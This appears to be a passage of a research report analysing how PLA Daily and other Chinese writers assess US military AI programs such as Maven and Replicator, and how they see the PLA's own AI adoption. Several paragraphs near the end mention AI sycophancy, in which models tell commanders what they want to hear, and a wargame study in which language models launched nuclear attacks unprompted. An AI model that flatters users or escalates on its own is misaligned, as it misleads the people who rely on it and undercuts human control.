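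Replicator was much more concrete. Hicks unveiled it in August 2023 as a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous ships, aircraft and drones to overwhelm Chinese forces, according to The Intercept (2024). She argued that the United States could not win a future war with China using only its human-operated weapons, Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. Hicks and her former speechwriter later recounted the program's history in *Move Fast and Scale* and offered it as a model for reforming the Pentagon.

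PLA Daily's reaction to either announcement is hard to trace, but its writers had been thinking about mass drone warfare for some time, with the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia as their main example. A PLA Daily essay of 21 July 2021 described how Azerbaijan used reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones against Armenian air defenses and ground troops, and how Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. The essay concluded that the defender had the wider choice of tools because it could combine expensive and cheap weapons, crewed and uncrewed, which was an optimistic reading given that Armenia lost the war. If that conclusion is right, a program like Replicator is less threatening.

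Two civilian scholars in China, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), predict in an international relations journal that the Pentagon's turn to AI will prompt other countries to make similar changes and so intensify the competition. They also expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, because the technology spreads easily and its use is hard to trace. Their mild advice to China is to watch closely and prepare.

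### How much PLA Daily's writers expect of AI

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. His findings about AI rest on the 132 that discussed intelligentization. Takagi does not discuss Replicator or the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, but because he read only theory articles, he would have missed any report about either on the foreign-military pages.

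He counted 40 articles on AI in military decisions, 27 on uncrewed weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and ten on battlefield awareness. Many writers expected AI to speed up commanders' decisions. Some described three phases, in which AI first improves human decisions, perhaps by finding similar battles in history, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions during the fighting. One writer cited AI beating 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam as evidence that the last phase was coming, and said AI might soon surpass most commanders.

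Other PLA Daily writers explained why a chatbot's success on a law exam is a poor predictor of its usefulness in battle. They wrote that military data is often unlabeled and that enemies deliberately corrupt it through camouflage and deception. A chatbot asked about military matters missing from its training data, they added, can give only random answers. Li and Zheng had described false data as a problem for the American network in 2020. By 2023 their colleagues were treating it as a problem for military AI in general, which would include the PLA's own.

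The articles also warned of weapons escaping human control, unintended first strikes, and operations moving too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, in response to American experts who had suggested that Chinese theorists overlook them. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw little attention to escalation or loss of control in PLA publications. Takagi counted the articles that promote particular uses of AI but gives no count of those containing warnings, which he describes only as "some" or "many." Both findings could be right if the warnings make up a small share of the whole.

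Takagi asks whether the PLA is overestimating AI and leaves the question partly open. To support the view that it is, he points to the 1920s, when the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others claimed that bombers could win wars by terrorizing civilians. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. Takagi believes that theories built on a single technology usually fail because war depends on too many other things. As a counterexample, he cites Germany, which worked out how to use tanks while they were still primitive and in 1940 defeated a French army that had more and better ones.

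PLA Daily's optimists reply that new forms of war may make these problems irrelevant. They compare them to the manure from early twentieth-century London's 300,000 horses, which the city had no good way to get rid of until cars replaced the horses. This argument would excuse almost any defect in any technology. Unreliable data is also a problem with AI itself, so moving to a kind of war that relies more heavily on AI would make it worse.

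Chinese defense experts wrote in specialist journals about technical obstacles facing their own military, including the difficulty of collecting usable data and of building AI systems that commanders could trust. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, documents these concerns, drawing on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare.

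## 2025 and 2026: generative AI, Maven in combat and the flaws the paper sees

By the autumn of 2026, PLA Daily's writers could examine American combat operations as well as plans and exercises. A commentator in the paper had already called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI in war. On 12 October, the paper published two articles with more detail, one on Maven and one on AI in military command around the world.

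### Maven becomes permanent

Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin (2026), in *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US Military Uses Maven to Drive Its Intelligent Transformation"), begin with a memorandum that the US deputy secretary of defense issued in March 2026. By their account, it made the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, a standard, permanent program and required the Pentagon to complete the change within the fiscal year. Maven started as a tool for recognizing objects in drone video. Zhang and Li write that it is now a permanent part of American joint command, as a standard combat system within JADC2.

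PLA Daily explains how Maven works. The system takes in data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and from the electromagnetic spectrum and computer networks. It lines up the reports by time and place, removes duplicates and corrects contradictions to produce a single picture of the battlefield. Image recognition and large military AI models then pick out valuable targets, such as command posts, air defense sites and missile launchers, rank the threats and draft plans. Maven also connects the sensors to units that can strike, chooses among those units within limits on collateral damage, and assesses the results.

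Some of this is probably closer to the Pentagon's goal than to what Maven can do now. Zhang and Li write that Maven effectively breaks down the data barriers between the services, but later in the same article they list connecting the services' command systems among the Pentagon's future plans.

Zhang and Li give three examples of Maven in combat:

- **Ukraine:** US forces used computing centers abroad to combine reconnaissance data, removed sensitive details and passed allies the locations of Russian artillery, supply hubs and command posts. They also used the war to improve Maven's algorithms.
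- **Venezuela:** In the American operation called Absolute Resolve, Maven told military targets from civilian ones in a crowded city and helped coordinate special forces, aircraft and electronic jamming.
- **Iran:** Maven quickly screened more than a thousand important targets, coordinated weapons from different services and cut the kill chain to minutes. It also assessed damage automatically and planned second strikes.

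PLA Daily credits the Ukraine example to unnamed "foreign media" and cites no source for the other two. This makes the article weak evidence of how Maven performed, though it is still good evidence of what the paper's readers learned about the system.

The Iran figures are also hard to interpret. Screening a target is different from finding or hitting it, and Zhang and Li do not report how many targets the system got wrong. They also do not explain at what point they start timing the kill chain. A time of minutes is not new by PLA Daily's earlier figures, since a contributor in 2021 had put the time needed to observe, decide and act in Iraq in 2003 at ten minutes. Keeping up that pace across a thousand targets would be new, but the article has no figures showing whether US forces did so.

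### The flaws in Maven

Zhang and Li end with Maven's weaknesses, which they say tests and operations have exposed. Heavy jamming, city buildings, camouflage and deception make it noticeably less accurate. Storing so much secret data in one place creates a security risk. In intense fighting, Maven can give commanders more information than they can absorb, which worsens their decisions. Allied countries' laws on where data may go also make it harder to share intelligence across borders.

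The point about cities fits poorly with the Venezuelan example, in which Maven supposedly distinguished targets well in complicated urban terrain. Both could be true if Venezuelan forces did little to jam or deceive the system, but Zhang and Li do not discuss this.

Their list partly repeats the doubts about JADC2 that Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang raised in 2020, such as the problem of excessive and false data. The 2020 article also stressed rivalry between the US services, which is not on the new list. Zhang and Li assume that the Americans have a working system and ask under what conditions it fails.

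They never mention China or offer the PLA advice. A PLA officer could easily treat the flaws as things to attack in a war with the United States, or as mistakes to avoid when building a Chinese equivalent, since PLA researchers worry about similar problems in their own systems. Wang and colleagues found articles about enemies feeding false signals, maps and videos to Chinese AI, and about attacks on the computing centers and power plants it needs.

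### Agents, data platforms and large models

The second article of 12 October, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu's (2026) *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI Is Reshaping the Command Support System of Modern War"), has a much wider subject. It covers intelligence, decisions, strikes and damage assessment, with examples from a different set of countries for each. Li and Ji both work at the National Defense University's joint operations college, like Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote PLA Daily's 2025 essay on AGI.

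Li and Ji open with an American experiment at Nellis Air Force Base, the fifth in a series, which tested whether AI could process large amounts of battlefield data and suggest courses of action. Their main claim about the United States is that it has moved from single algorithms to a combination of agents, data platforms and large models. An agent is an AI program that can carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. A data platform supplies the agents and models with information.

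Their evidence comes from three programs. GenAI.mil gives US military staff generative AI at different levels of secrecy for analyzing intelligence, interpreting images and video, and drafting documents. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in 2026, is the second flagship project under its new AI strategy. The third is a commercial product from the American company Dataminr, whose agents search public sources on their own. Li and Ji write that the US military has already built it into Maven.

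The Pentagon published the strategy in January 2026. According to Sputnik's *五角大楼：AI或助美军实现“未战先胜”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, it calls for wider use of AI in combat, intelligence and administration, especially to support decisions and command. This is consistent with Li and Ji's account of the strategy's direction, but they show less about the Pentagon's progress. They do not report how many people use GenAI.mil or how well it works, and one of their three examples is a project the Pentagon had only recently launched.

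Li and Ji also make the competition look less like a race between two countries. Ukraine receives at least as much attention as the United States. They describe Ukraine's Delta system, which combines reports from drones, satellites and the internet, and repeat a report that ten Ukrainians using it defeated two NATO battalions in a 2025 exercise. They also cover Russia's Svod command system, Israeli targeting software, a French command system designed to keep working after losing part of its network, and NATO's nine-month trial of software from the American company Anduril. They give one sentence to the American AMORPHOUS system, which they say controlled several types of drone in the war with Iran.

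Their advice to the PLA is short and general. They want it to keep up with military AI, move data quickly among all parts of the force and improve how people and machines share the work of command. They expect the leading systems to be spread out and able to repair themselves after an attack. They also want human checks and a traceable chain of responsibility, because a faulty algorithm will make mistakes quickly.

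### Where the accusations appear

Neither pair of writers condemns the American programs. Li and Ji mention the controversy over Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants and generated lists of targets. But they explicitly call for vigilance only toward Japan, which in March 2026 hired Fujitsu to develop AI agents to help commanders make decisions, on a budget of about 100 million yen (less than a million US dollars). The warning probably reflects China's relations with Japan more than the project's military importance.

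The PLA is much harsher elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report that when Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI, Junzhengping Studio, one of the PLA's official social media accounts, warned of "immeasurable risks to the world". It also urged the United States not to open Pandora's box. Google had left Project Maven after the protests of 2018, and the PLA was now objecting to its return to military work that China expects from its own technology firms.

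Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology made a more substantial argument in 2024. They wrote that a certain "hegemonic country" would have fewer reasons to hold back from intervening in other regions once it had deployed autonomous weapons widely. They did not name the United States but clearly meant it. Their argument assumes that a government fights more readily when it risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it would apply equally to China, with its large investment in drones.

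Chinese coverage outside the PLA could also be matter-of-fact. In September 2026 the web portal China.com reported President Trump's plan for an "AI Force" under the headline *特朗普称将组建AI部队 加速美军智能化转型* (2026) ("Trump Says He Will Form an AI Force, Speeding Up the US Military's Intelligent Transformation"). The article introduced the plan as part of an American effort to keep the global lead in AI.

The tone probably differs partly because the audiences do. Officers who may have to fight an American force need to know how its systems work, and moral criticism does not help them much. A social media account is better placed to influence public opinion. But state news agencies often republish PLA Daily's articles on AI for civilian readers, so the division is not strict.

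### Keeping a human in charge

PLA Daily's advice for the PLA appeared mostly in its theory articles, and much of it concerned the commander. In an early example from January 2025, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu argued that AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons, because it would also speed up scientific progress. They compared today's AI to cyberwarfare, from which many countries had once expected too much. They advised studying AGI to avoid falling behind, supervising it more closely, and guarding against a surprise attack by an enemy using it.

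The essay doesn't discuss any Pentagon program, but it uses American research, including a wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Rong and Hu credit the study to Cornell University, although the researchers worked mainly at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern. Cornell ran the website where the study first appeared, so they or their source probably assumed that Cornell had produced it.

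On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily raised a more practical worry, AI sycophancy, which is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. Liu Zhen (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, quotes the article as calling this a "severe threat". The PLA Daily writer blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. A commander who already prefers one plan might get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. The writer expected this to cause more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage as the military used generative AI for intelligence, wargames and command.

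This seriously weakens the paper's usual answer to the risks of AI, which is to leave the final decision to a human. If the machine's analysis is skewed toward what the commander wants to hear, the commander's approval adds little protection. Zhang and Li's point about overloaded American commanders raises a similar problem, since an officer with too much to read may accept the first recommendation.

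PLA Daily nevertheless repeated the usual answer on 3 December 2026, in *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How Command Skills Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms"). The article said that algorithms are better at fast calculation and finding patterns, while people understand complicated situations, make value judgments and take ultimate responsibility. Lim's counts show how often PLA Daily has affirmed the commander's authority since 2018. The argument is strongest on responsibility, because that remains with a person however capable the machine becomes. The claim that only people can understand complicated situations depends on what AI can do, which has been changing quickly.

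The autumn articles differed over how much the technology itself changes war. On 1 October, *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military Rules Come Before Algorithms") called AI the high ground of great-power military rivalry but said a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting power. It argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had not changed war through technology alone, because organization, tactics and command also mattered. On this view, an American lead in models is less alarming than it looks. Three weeks later, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) ("Grasp the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization") opened with a quotation from Friedrich Engels that new military technology changes the way armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

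Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasp How Combat Systems Evolve Toward Intelligentization"), tried to fit human control into a theory of how armies change. They describe three stages:

1. A military adds AI to its existing structure and gets better results in particular tasks.
2. The structure itself becomes the obstacle, so the military reorganizes its command and units around AI.
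3. The whole system learns and adapts largely by itself, while people set its rules and intervene when necessary.

In the second and third stages, commanders would write rules in advance and let many small units make their own decisions within them. This would be a big change for the PLA if Kania is right that its senior officers tend to keep decisions to themselves. Sheng and colleagues expect that people may eventually move "outside the loop", yet still insist on ultimate human control. They try to reconcile the two by having people write the rules and make the final judgment. But people outside the loop may learn of a mistake only after a missile has landed.

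Their safeguards are more specific than most. The PLA would test a system's stability before using it, record how it reaches its conclusions, and hand a decision back to a person whenever the system's confidence is low. That last measure would not catch a system that is confident but wrong, as a skillfully deceived one might be.

Sheng and colleagues describe an AI competition among "major countries", each trying to avoid an obvious gap in capability, and do not single out the United States. They warn that autonomous offensive weapons could make conflict more likely and damage strategic stability, and they call for widely accepted international red lines. Their article does not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that PLA publications had paid little attention to escalation, because it appeared in November 2026, well after the period Wang and colleagues reviewed.

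### Learning faster than the enemy

Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei (2026) gave the most ambitious advice the same month, in *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age"). They argue that weapons and command networks are approaching physical limits on speed, so making them faster brings less and less benefit. They expect the next advantage to go to the side that improves its force faster during the fighting.

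They describe three ways to do this. A single aircraft could learn from its own missions, even with poor communications. Engineers could test new software on a digital copy of the battlefield before sending it to real equipment. Units could also upload what they have learned to a shared network, so that a fighter pilot who meets a new enemy tactic in one place could help pilots elsewhere within minutes. As an example of using a digital copy, they cite the military of an unnamed "strong power", most likely the United States, which they say has greatly shortened the time it takes to update its ships' software.

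War matters so much to this argument because it gives AI systems plenty of realistic examples to learn from. In peacetime, an enemy hides its tactics and the real performance of its weapons. Fighting reveals both, so a secret weapon might surprise the other side only once.

As a countermeasure, Yuan and colleagues tell the PLA to treat slowing the enemy's learning as an important combat task. They say it should find out when and how enemy platforms update their software during missions, what route the information takes and which communications they use, and then look for the best moment and place to interfere. Maven fits the description of a likely target, since Zhang and Li report that US forces kept improving its algorithms during the war in Ukraine. But Yuan and colleagues mention neither Maven nor the United States, so PLA Daily's readers would have had to make the connection themselves.

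The essay also revives the leapfrog argument in a new form. It presents wartime learning as a way for the PLA to avoid competing with its opponent in the same kind of capability at the same level. This is a better argument than Li Minghai's in 2018 because it explains how a force that starts with worse systems might catch up if it learns faster.

It has an obvious weakness, though. Yuan and colleagues write that the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker as a war goes on, and Sheng and colleagues use almost the same words. If combat data is that valuable, the advantage should go to the military that has been collecting it. PLA Daily itself reports that the Americans have used Maven in three conflicts, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Data from Iran would be only partly useful against Chinese forces, which have different equipment and tactics, but the experience of updating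 a system during combat would be easier to carry over.

### Integration

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals, along with news coverage and officers' statements, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Their main conclusion is that PLA writers care most about integrating AI across the whole kill chain. That means adding AI to each step, combining information from every domain, coordinating groups of uncrewed systems and moving data among them. This emphasis matched the leadership's priorities. In March 2025 Xi Jinping told military delegates to China's legislature to speed up the development of "new quality combat power", a term PLA writers closely associate with AI.

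In one of the PLA Daily articles in the review, officers from an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command proposed a system that works rather like a delivery app. Commanders would publish a list of targets instead of assigning a weapon to each one in advance. Software would then compare the available weapons, give each one a task and complete the kill chain by itself. The proposal closely resembles Zhang and Li's later description of how Maven chooses units for a strike, although the officers put more emphasis on autonomy.

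The similarity does not show that they copied Maven. Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's interests in AI do not differ much from those of other countries, and any military that wants to strike many targets quickly will probably consider something similar. PLA writers seem to have become more confident about the outcome. In 2018 Li Minghai feared that a technological generation gap could leave China behind. By 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, was describing intelligentization as a way to open "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

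The public evidence for that confidence is thin. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouse supplies. They found only concepts in PLA publications for faster combat decisions and cooperation among groups of AI-controlled weapons, with no concrete applications or published results. State television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in swarm tests, but a test without an enemy is much easier than combat. The PLA may be keeping its more advanced work secret, but its own researchers complained of too little real-world data and of officers who did not understand AI well enough to use it. A 2025 PLA Daily article made the second point by comparing AI to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill.
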